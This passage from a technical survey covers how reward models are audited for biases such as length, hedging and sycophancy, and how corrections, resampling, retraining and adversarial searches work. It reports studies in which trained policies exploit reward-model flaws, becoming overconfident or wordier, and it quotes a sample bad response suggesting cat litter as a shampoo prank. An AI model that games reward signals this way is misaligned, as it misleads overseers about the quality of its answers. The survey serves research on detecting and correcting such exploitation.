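They tested the corrected reward models using best-of-N selection, with 64 generated answers to each problem in a new mathematics set. Within each set of answers, they measured the correlation between length and score. The average magnitude of this correlation across five reward models fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the correlation moved towards zero in all five. The share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

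This is good evidence that the internal difference between an edited response and its original also appears between unedited responses of different lengths. The practical benefit was small, partly because the correlation was already weak. For best-of-N on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the researchers built a new direction from 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others, because the choice of data for building the direction matters in open-ended settings. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five reward models selected better responses after an adjustment for length. Since the direction was built and tested on the same kind of prompt, this doesn't show that a correction learned from mathematics would have worked on AlpacaEval.

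Fein and colleagues applied the mathematics direction to the varied responses in RewardBench 2. In an older reward model that favoured verbose solutions, this correction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. One recent reward model had penalised verbosity in the edited mathematics solutions, but its scores correlated positively with length in RewardBench 2. The correction raised that correlation from 0.267 to 0.305.

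The two results for the recent model are compatible, because longer natural responses may be better in other ways, and a padded solution to a simple sum is different from a detailed answer to a hard question. But an auditor who looked only at the mathematics edits would conclude that this reward model penalises length, and might wrongly predict that best-of-N with it would select short responses to every kind of prompt.

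Fein and colleagues also learned a correction from an artificial edit. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and others with a plain statement, then removed the direction that separated the two kinds. In RewardBench 2 cases where the corrected and original reward models preferred different responses, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing more uncertainty. A fixed phrase was therefore enough to find a direction related to uncertainty in ordinary responses, even though the edited answers were not a representative sample of hedging.

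In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) learned corrections from both natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites, then tested the effect of removing each source. They trained one internal measurement for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. On new pairs of responses, measurements trained on both sources had an average correlation of 0.55 with natural differences in the attributes. Without the natural differences in training, the correlation dropped to 0.17, although the measurements still moved in the right direction on every controlled rewrite. Measurements that passed a test on rewrites could therefore still track natural differences poorly. Some of the drop is expected, because the full version was trained on the same kind of natural differences used in the test.

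Despite the correlation of 0.17, corrections based on the rewrites alone improved average accuracy by 13.7 points on a test set of natural chatbot responses in which style conflicts with people's preferences. A correction can apparently work fairly well even when the measurement behind it is poor.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on edited pairs mixed with ordinary preference data, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Average accuracy on the natural test set rose from 32.8% to 37.0%. The change ranged from a gain of 15.0 points to a loss of 2.5 across reward models, so training on edits can improve performance on natural responses but does not do so reliably.

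Using natural responses doesn't guarantee a good correction either. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and others that estimates the relationship between length and score over many prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and score, with all prompts pooled, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four recent reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one, whatever its direction. On mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The method had partly corrected for differences between prompts, which don't affect which response to a given prompt scores highest.

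### From scores to an optimised policy

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a developer corrects one bias in a reward model and then trains a policy with it. The correction removes one way for the policy to earn a high score, so training pushes the policy towards another. They call this reward bias substitution. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already studied a different problem, overoptimisation, in which training too hard against a fixed reward model eventually makes a policy worse.

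Their analysis starts from the optimal policy under a drift penalty, whose effects earlier examples used. In symbols, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting policy, *r* is the score and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The formula multiplies what the starting policy already writes, so two policies trained with the same reward model can end up very different.

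To describe a bias, they use linear reliance, the straight-line weights introduced earlier. If Φ is the list of a response's attribute values, the weights are

$$g=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r]$$

where the averages are over the audit distribution. For example, suppose a reward model adds one point for flattery in short responses and nothing in long ones. If 80% of the audit's responses are short and flattery is equally common in both kinds, the weight on flattery is 0.8. If only 20% of the policy's responses are short, the weight there is 0.2.

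If the score is a weighted sum of the attributes, the weights are the same under every distribution, but an audit still can't predict the results of training.

Suppose a reward model's score includes length, confidence and accuracy, each in standard deviations, with a weight of 1 on length and 1 on accuracy. Users care only about accuracy, so the developer deletes the length term. If the attributes follow a normal distribution and β is 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy implies that this deletion changes the average of each attribute by −2 times its correlation with length in the starting policy's responses.

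| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

If the starting policy hedges more in longer responses, for instance, rewarding length also encourages hedging. Removing the reward for length then makes the policy hedge less, even though the developer never changed how the reward model scores hedging.

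All four rows use the same reward model and correction and differ only in the starting policy. Any test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses must therefore give the same result for all four. Lamparth and colleagues prove this as an impossibility theorem, which holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward (how good each response really is). A larger benchmark of the same kind or more realistic edits wouldn't help, because neither would supply the missing information about the policy.

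They also prove that a broader evaluation can distinguish the four outcomes. In plain steps, the evaluator has to:

1. Optimise a policy with the original reward model.
2. Optimise another from the same starting point, with the same drift penalty, using the corrected reward model.
3. Compare the average true reward of the two policies' responses.
4. Compare the average level of every other unwanted attribute.

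This half of the result is less surprising, since the researchers define the outcomes by these comparisons. It is also harder to apply than it looks, because the evaluator needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a list of unwanted attributes, and training could shift the policy towards an attribute that isn't on the list. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their procedure can rule out substitution only among the attributes that someone measures. They recommend using best-of-N or a short training run, trying at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

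Correlations like those in the table occur in natural responses. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt. An auditor who makes a response more flattering by adding praise usually makes it longer, whereas the language models' own flattering responses to prompts like these tend to be shorter.

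### What the theorem implies for measuring a bias

The impossibility theorem concerns whether someone can certify that a correction worked. It doesn't show that perturbation audits measure biases wrongly. In the example above, an auditor who lengthened responses by one standard deviation and held everything else fixed would find the correct effect, one point, for all four starting policies.

The auditor could use the measurement to predict correctly that training will make the policy write less, but not whether it will make the policy more confident or less accurate. Deleting the length term shortens the average response by two standard deviations in every row of the table, because length always has a correlation of 1 with itself.

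Two things can go wrong when an auditor uses results from edited pairs to draw conclusions about a trained policy. The attribute may affect reward differently in the policy's responses, which is the concern about realism. Or its effect may be the same, but training may change other attributes too, as in this example. More realistic edits address only the first problem.

Both problems are likely in real reward models. Their scores are not simple weighted sums of attributes like length and confidence, so the weights will usually vary with the responses. Lamparth and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Ivison and others where the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. RewardBench uses complete responses rather than single-attribute edits, so this result is a warning about benchmarks in general.

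### A length penalty with side effects

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with GRPO and a leading open reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length from the score:

$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r - \lambda\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with each value. These are the average results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

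| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions without answer options | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Sycophancy did not clearly change either. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

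The experiment is weaker evidence about why these changes happened. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The shorter responses may have left out reasoning or detail that helped the policy answer correctly. The policy would then have become overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often.

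The penalty was also severe. With λ at 8, a response that is 34 tokens longer loses 2.7 points, enough to cancel a lead that implies a 94% chance of being preferred. Someone designing a correction for real use would probably estimate the length bias first and subtract less. The experiment shows that fixing one attribute can damage others, but not how often this happens when the correction is chosen carefully.

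### What published corrections leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to certify a successful correction. In five of the works, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when they retested the method. One of the two was the correction by Fein and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the survey. That correction still improved results for four of five reward models.

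Of the other 25 works, 12 evaluated a policy and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to other unwanted attributes. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. Many of the corrections may have worked, but a reader can't tell from the published results whether the policies developed new biases.

Liu and colleagues provide more of the necessary evidence for their own method. They trained two small policies with GRPO, using either an original reward model or a version with several biases corrected. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' responses for quality on a scale of 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

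| Policy | Reward model used in training | Average words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Corrected | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Corrected | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

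Both policies became wordier and more sycophantic when trained with the original reward model, and the correction prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. The researchers learned the correction partly from controlled rewrites, so this is encouraging evidence that such data can help with a trained policy. But they also used natural differences between responses, so the rewrites may have contributed little. They tested only one of their five reward models in training, the one with the lowest accuracy on the natural style test before correction, so there was more bias to remove. These results also don't include confidence, the attribute that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

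### How far the results carry over

There is fairly good evidence that edits reveal something real about natural responses. The strongest result is from Fein and colleagues, who learned a correction for mathematics from rewrites and nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score in unedited answers. The corrections for uncertainty and style also support this. The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is often relevant to deciding which biases deserve attention, but it lacks the reward models' preferences on new natural pairs, so it isn't evidence for or against this.

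The evidence that the size of an effect carries over is much weaker. Demir and colleagues found that it more than doubled between two very similar sets of responses, and one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested appeared to penalise length in edited mathematics but not in natural text. An auditor can therefore reasonably take a clear result on edited pairs as a reason to look for the same bias in a policy's own responses to similar prompts, but shouldn't use the measured size to predict how large that bias will be. However realistic the edits are, predicting the side effects of training requires a policy as well as a reward model.

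## Replacing text by sampling from its conditional distribution

A rewriter can produce odd text because it follows an instruction to add or remove an attribute, whether or not the result suits the rest of the response. Conditional sampling needs no such instruction. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Remove part of an input, such as a word or a sentence.
2. Draw several replacements from what is likely to appear in the gap, given the rest of the input.
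3. Run the model on the input with each replacement.
4. Subtract the average of these outputs from the output for the original.

If *y*<sub>i</sub> is the part removed and *y*<sub>−i</sub> is everything else, the effect of that part on the output of a model *f* is

$$\Delta_i=f(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y_i\sim p(\tilde y_i\mid y_{-i})}\bigl[f(y_{-i},\tilde y_i)\bigr]$$

A positive effect means that the part raises the output compared with what usually appears in its place.

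Unlike conditional Shapley values, this formula never gives credit to a part that the model ignores, because everything else in the input stays fixed.

### Filling gaps in images and sentences

To explain an image classifier's output, researchers used to hide part of a photograph by blurring it or covering it with grey or random colours. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead used an image generator to fill the hidden region with content that fit its surroundings. They then searched for the smallest region that had to stay visible for the classifier's answer to remain the same.

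Images with generated fills seem to have been more normal for the classifier. When the researchers filled random holes in 1,000 photographs, the classifier gave the correct label a higher probability with the two strongest generators than with blur or plain colours. The explanations had mixed results. One test measures whether the explanation picks out a small region that the classifier can recognise on its own, and lower scores are better. The best generator scored −0.02 and the crude fills scored 0.73 to 0.84. In another test, the region had to match a box that people had drawn around the object. The best generator failed on 57% of photographs and the crude fills on 51–53%. Chang and colleagues reply that the important region can be much smaller than the object, which is reasonable, since a classifier might recognise a bird from its head alone.

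*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) applied the idea to words, drawing replacements from BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. In one example, a classifier correctly labelled the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Harbecke and Alt replaced "forced" 100 times. The probability of the negative label stayed near 1 when the replacement was "cold" or "old", but fell close to 0 when it was "warm" or "beautiful". Conditional sampling therefore gave "forced" a large effect. None of the five older methods in their comparison, which included deleting the word, did so.

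Across three tasks, the effects from conditional sampling correlated only moderately with those from deletion. The correlation was 0.60 for judging how two sentences relate, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical whichever word it is. The choice of method therefore matters, but we can't tell from these correlations which method is right. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

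Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, developed nearly the same method and tried to check its accuracy. In one of their examples, a classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowered the probability to 0.890, as if the comma made the sentence more positive. Replacing it with "a", a more natural choice, lowered the probability only to 0.977.

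They found the same pattern on a larger scale, using film reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of each word. Words labelled neutral had an average effect of 0.175 with blank tokens and 0.053 with conditional sampling. Of the words labelled positive, 72% were among the ten with the largest effects under conditional sampling, compared with 64% for blank tokens. This is decent evidence, although the labels describe what the words mean, not what the classifier uses. A third test, which replaces the most important words and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls, also favoured conditional sampling. But BERT supplied the replacements in that test as well, which probably gave the method an advantage.

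The quality of the replacements made a large difference. With standard BERT, the words "movie" and "film" had effects of 0.631 and 0.256 on the sentiment of one review. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, these effects fell to 0.321 and 0.007. Standard BERT had presumably been producing words that are normal in general English but unusual in a review. An auditor of a reward model would likewise need a sampler that matches the reference distribution, not just one that produces fluent text.

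For a single word, the auditor can calculate the average over possible replacements almost exactly. BERT has 30,522 possible tokens, but Kim and colleagues got practically the same effects using only the roughly 791 with a probability above one in 100,000. With a threshold of one in 1,000, about 33 tokens were enough for a correlation of 0.993 with the full calculation. An auditor who removes a whole sentence can't list all the likely replacements and has to rely on a random sample.

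### Learning what belongs in the gap

When the inputs are rows of numbers, one can look for similar rows and borrow their values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, did this by giving each row in the training data the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, calculated only from the known features. With a small σ, only the closest rows count, so the estimate is noisy. With a very large σ, all rows count equally and the method becomes marginal replacement.

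They also tried assuming that the features follow a normal distribution or a more flexible related distribution. In a simulation with ten features, where they could calculate the correct conditional Shapley values, marginal replacement had an average error of 1.182. Borrowing from similar rows reduced this to 0.307. The best method, with an error of 0.199, borrowed from similar rows when at most three features were known and assumed a normal distribution otherwise.

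Aas and colleagues then explained the predictions of a model that estimates the risk of mortgage default from 28 features of people's bank accounts. For one customer, the best method from the simulation attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to one group of features, while marginal replacement attributed the largest decrease to the same group. The correct values are unknown, so the example shows only that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

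Borrowing from similar cases would not work for text, because almost no two long responses share the same surrounding sentences. Frye and colleagues developed two methods that learn from the data as a whole. One of them trains a generative model called a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each case into a few hidden numbers *z*, and a decoder reconstructs the case from them. Another encoder learns to guess the hidden numbers from the known features *x*<sub>S</sub> alone. To fill a gap, the method guesses the hidden numbers and then decodes them:

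$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p_\theta(x'\mid z)\,r_\psi(z\mid x_S)\,dz$$

where *r*<sub>ψ</sub> is the encoder that sees only the known features and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the decoder.

The other method generates no replacements. It trains a second model *g*, called a surrogate, to look at only the known features and predict what the original model *f* outputs for the complete case. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\bigr]$$

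The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean output over all cases that share the known values, which is what conditional sampling is meant to estimate. The original model processes only real cases, so its behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't affect the result.

Frye and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the original model's output from partial information. These are the average squared errors.

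| Data | Marginal replacement | Generative model | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Shellfish | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect method would have some error, because the known features don't fully determine the output. On the drug data, the surrogate came very close to the lowest possible error, but the generative model closed only about half the gap between marginal replacement's error and that minimum. These data have only ten yes-or-no features, so a generative model for text could easily leave more error.

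The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model to reach the same precision. But every new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can help explain any number of models trained on the same data.

Besides the outlier, census and drug experiments, the researchers compared conditional sampling with marginal replacement on two other tasks. In the first, a neural network classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as young or old from eight measurements, most of them closely related lengths and weights. They then divided the network's accuracy among the measurements. Marginal replacement gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the network would do better without it, while conditional sampling gave every measurement a positive share. In the second task, which used handwritten digits, conditional sampling highlighted the pen strokes,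 while marginal replacement spread weaker effects over the whole area. Both results favour conditional sampling, but they are weaker evidence than the outlier experiment because nobody knew the correct explanation in advance.

### Resampling a sentence in a response

No published study appears to have audited a reward model with conditional sampling. Reber and colleagues rewrite whole responses according to instructions. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide the score of a reward model for reasoning steps among its tokens by estimating how the score would change if a meaningless token replaced each one. Training with these token scores improved results on mathematics problems, but that doesn't show how the reward model treats realistic alternatives. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024)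 divides the score according to the reward model's attention to each token and replaces nothing. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for explaining language models' reasoning, still uses a fixed replacement, masking parts of the prompt with the end-of-text token.

It is fairly clear how an audit with conditional sampling would work. The auditor takes a response *y* that the policy wrote for prompt *x*, masks one sentence, and has the policy write *K* replacements that fit the prompt and the surrounding text. The estimated effect of the sentence is

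$$\hat\Delta_i=r(x,y)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r\bigl(x,\,y_{-i},\,\tilde y_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. The policy writes, "What a brilliant question! Cool it quickly, freeze it in portions and reheat it until it steams." The reward model scores this response 4.0. The auditor masks the opening sentence and draws four replacements.

| Replacement for the opening sentence | Score of the whole response |
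|---|---|
| "Yes, cooked rice freezes well." | 3.6 |
| "Great question!" | 3.9 |
| "Yes, you can." | 3.2 |
| "Absolutely, and it keeps for about a month." | 3.7 |

The average is 3.6, so the original opening raises the score by 0.4 compared with what the policy would otherwise write there. This difference matters for best-of-N sampling, where the response might compete with drafts that begin in these other ways.

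However, the 0.4 difference does not isolate the effect of flattery. One of the replacements, "Great question!", is also flattering, and leaving it out lowers the average to 3.5 and raises the difference to 0.5. The other three replacements also answer the question, whereas the original opening doesn't. If answering it is worth 0.3 points, flattery is worth 0.8. Telling a rewriter to remove only the flattery would be an attempt to measure the 0.8 directly. Conditional sampling compares a sentence with realistic alternatives, which usually differ from it in several ways.

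If the policy wrote the original responses, and a perfect sampler draws each replacement from the policy's distribution given the text around the gap, then the resampled responses have the same distribution as the originals and are just as realistic. The average change in score over all responses must then be zero, because resampling adds flattering openings as often as it removes them. The auditor therefore has to average over a chosen group, such as the responses that originally opened with flattery.

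The auditor can also use the zero average to check the sampler, by replacing the sentence at the same position in a large random sample of the policy's responses, whatever it says, and averaging the change in score. If the average is clearly above or below zero, the replacements differ from the policy's sentences in some way that affects the score. An average near zero is less conclusive, because errors in different directions can cancel.

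### Text after the gap

Most policies generate text from left to right, so each sentence is based only on the text before it. For example, if the masked sentence is "You can do this in three ways" and the response then describes all three, a policy given only the earlier text might generate "There are two ways to do this", which is fluent but contradicts the rest.

The correct probability of a replacement *s* depends on the text on both sides:

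$$p(s\mid x,\text{before},\text{after})\;\propto\;p(s\mid x,\text{before})\;p(\text{after}\mid x,\text{before},s)$$

An auditor could therefore draw many candidates from the policy and weight each one by the probability that the policy would continue it with the existing later text. This is importance weighting, so a few candidates can again dominate the result. If one candidate makes each of the next 200 tokens 5% less likely than another does, its weight is nearly 29,000 times smaller. The dominant candidates would probably be close copies of the original sentence, since the policy generated the later text as a continuation of it.

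No correction is necessary when the masked sentence is the last one, so audits of closing summaries or offers of further help would be a good place to start. For earlier sentences, the auditor could show a language model the text on both sides of the gap and ask it to fill the gap. The result should be more coherent, but its probabilities would no longer be those of the policy writing normally. BERT uses both sides without needing an instruction, but Harbecke and Alt warn that even its single-word replacements can be grammatical and still make no sense for the task. They also expect the errors to grow as more text is missing.

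If another model fills the gap, the replacements may also differ in style from the original. The auditor can reduce this problem by sorting the replacements and comparing them with one another. In the rice example, the flattering replacement scores 3.9 and the others average 3.5, a difference of 0.4. The same model wrote all four, so a bonus for its style would largely cancel, much as it does between the two rewrites in RATE.

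### Attributes that rarely change, and the cost of sampling

Replacements that restore the original attribute reduce its measured effect. If 75% of replacements restore it and nothing else differs, the average change is a quarter of the attribute's effect.

The problem is worst when the rest of the response almost determines the attribute. The earlier reward model scores refusals four points higher without an apology. If the policy apologises in 99% of refusals, masking the apology and resampling would change the score by only 0.04 points on average. With 100 replacements, there is a 37% chance that every one contains an apology and the auditor finds no effect. Sorting the replacements by whether they contain an apology would fix the diluted average, but collecting 50 without one would still take about 5,000 draws.

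This is another instance of the overlap problem. An auditor looking for weaknesses that reinforcement learning might exploit would do better to delete the apology, even if the resulting text is unusual.

Some attributes are also spread over the whole response. If nine sentences are formal, a good sampler will make the tenth formal too, so resampling one sentence at a time would suggest that formality hardly matters. Length is similar, since a new sentence is usually about as long as the old one. The auditor could mask several paragraphs at once, but the sampler would have less text to work from, and the replacements would change many other attributes.

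The amount of computation depends on how much of each response the auditor wants to explain. Drawing 50 replacements for every sentence in a 20-sentence response takes 1,000 new sentences and 1,000 scores, while RATE takes two rewrites and two scores. If the replacement scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 50 still has a standard error of 0.14. Shapley values would take far more computation, because 20 sentences have about a million subsets. Testing only the sentences with a particular attribute, such as flattering openings, would take much less.

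A surrogate like the one Frye and colleagues trained could reduce the computation further. It would be trained to predict the reward model's score for a complete response from a version with some sentences masked. Each masked response would then need one prediction instead of 50 replacements. However, the auditor would have no replacement sentences to read, so they couldn't easily see what the original was being compared with. The surrogate would be more useful for finding sentences to examine more closely than for measuring the effect of a particular attribute.

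### Retraining a model on masked inputs

Researchers can train a model on inputs with parts missing, so that it is familiar with such inputs, instead of making the test inputs more realistic. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach to test attribution methods. Its procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the pixels that a method rates as most important with a plain colour in both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier from scratch. If the method identified the important pixels, the new classifier should be much less accurate.

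Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original classifier's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 64%. Retraining is therefore needed because most of the drop came from the images being unlike the original training data, not from the loss of information. After retraining, several popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

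Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one the attribution method explained. The new classifier may rely on information that the original ignored. For example, if two regions of an image contain the same information, removing one may not lower the new classifier's accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on that region.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a related fault. Blurring a map of important pixels can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to cause this. On photographs of birds, a retrained classifier had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. ROAR can therefore favour a method that marks solid blocks over one that describes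 the classifier better.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, retrain the model that they want to explain. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden. Retraining lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with hidden tokens by up to 22.9 points.

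Their argument for doing this differs from the usual one. They say that if a trained model's confidence falls after someone removes a word, the removal clearly caused the fall, because only the input changed. But the model never learned how to treat the altered input, so its response may depend on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

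Retraining changed the explanations considerably. On a task about how two sentences relate, the researchers searched for small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence when it saw only those words. The best sets for ordinary models raised confidence by 1.7 points on average, much like the one-word question about Tesla. For the retrained models, even the best sets lowered it by 14.2 points. Explanations of the retrained models are probably more sensible, but we can't use them to learn how the ordinary models work.

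Hase and colleagues also report a result that seems to count against conditional sampling. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and tested five ways of handling the gaps on ordinary models. Averaging over likely replacements from a language model often gave accuracy more than ten points below the best method, which was either inserting a mask token or making the model ignore the gap. They take lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the model.

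That interpretation is doubtful for conditional sampling because a plausible replacement can change the correct answer. If "dull" in a negative film review becomes "charming", a classifier that now calls the review positive is right, but the test counts this as a mistake. A mask token, by contrast, hides the word without contradicting it. The result is better evidence that sampled replacements become unreliable when much of the text is missing, which is a good reason to resample only a sentence or two.

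A developer could train a reward model on masked responses in the same way. The audit would then describe the retrained reward model, so the developer would have to use that model instead of the original to train or filter the policy. Masking would also remove the sentence that made one response better in some pairs. If those pairs kept their original labels, the reward model would learn to predict from the remaining text how often people prefer each full response, which is close to what a surrogate learns. Hase and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy, but they tested only classifiers. The loss may be larger for reward models, because a preference can depend on a single sentence in a long response.

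## Testing on freshly generated and naturally occurring responses

Editing, resampling and masking all change part of an existing response. An auditor can also test a reward model on whole responses, which can come from a search for text that the reward model misjudges, from ordinary sampling of the policy, or from an existing preference dataset.

### Searching for misjudged responses

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. For the bad ones, they train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most probable next tokens and picks the token *v* that maximises

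$$r(x,[y_{<t},v])+\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The left-hand term is the score of the unfinished response with *v* added, and the right-hand term favours tokens that are likely under the policy π. REFORM looks for good responses with low scores by starting from an ordinary policy and steering towards low scores instead.

Reward models learn from complete responses, so unfinished ones are unfamiliar to them, and the score of an unfinished response is only a rough guide to its final score. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore score each response once it is complete. A new good response counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad response, and a new bad response counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one.

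They also check that the responses are plausible. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether each new response is about as harmful as the one it replaces. They score readability as (400 − perplexity)/400, using perplexity from GPT-2, an older language model, so a perplexity of 100 gives 0.75. Neither check compares the responses with those a deployed policy would produce.

The published examples suggest that many of them would fail such a comparison. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. REFORM's refusal mentions a "bad rabbbiath" and scores −3.56, while a response recommending dirt or cat litter scores 0.73. The limit of five candidate tokens probably allows these misspellings, because partway through a word only one continuation may make sense, but four others still qualify. Raising the limit to ten or more exposed more high-scoring bad responses but made the text less readable.

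Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random changes and with the attribute edits that Jiang and colleagues designed, using 512 test examples from each of two safety datasets. REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores, while the other methods rarely found any. The other methods also worked well for finding bad responses with high scores. Each method had only one attempt per example, so the attribute edits might have found more with repeated tries. REFORM also doesn't explain the failures it finds. An auditor would have to edit the shampoo refusal to learn whether it scored badly because of its spelling, its rambling or the refusal itself.

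Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then added failures to the training data, increasing it by about 10%, and retrained the reward model. In the published version, they report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. But the robustness tests used artificial changes such as misspellings and repeated harmful words, so they don't show that the reward model judges ordinary responses better. More relevant evidence comes from policies trained with the new reward model, which wrote slightly less harmful responses and stayed fluent.

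Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for responses far from the usual distribution. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy whose responses score high on the target reward model and low on a second one. For three leading reward models, the policy's response scored higher than an ordinary one, but human judges confirmed it was worse, in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Replacing words with synonyms achieved this in only 13–20% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

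Ordinary training tends not to produce these strange responses. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for too long against an undefended reward model, it often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. But adding about 1,000 of the strange responses to a reward model's training data let policies keep improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. Unrealistic responses can therefore expose weaknesses that matter in training. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it can miss mistakes that both reward models share. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* finds that current adversarial training often fails to protect against other kinds of attack.

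### Comparing a policy's own responses

The most realistic test responses are those the policy writes without steering. However, comparing responses that have an attribute with those that lack it reintroduces confounding, so the auditor has to measure the other differences between the two groups and adjust for them.

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a request for a how-to guide, half of them with lists. These are the average scores, with the number of responses in brackets.

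| Length | Without a list | With a list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 words | 2.0 (40) | 2.5 (10) | 0.5 |
| About 350 words | 4.0 (10) | 4.5 (40) | 0.5 |
| All responses | 2.4 (50) | 4.1 (50) | 1.7 |

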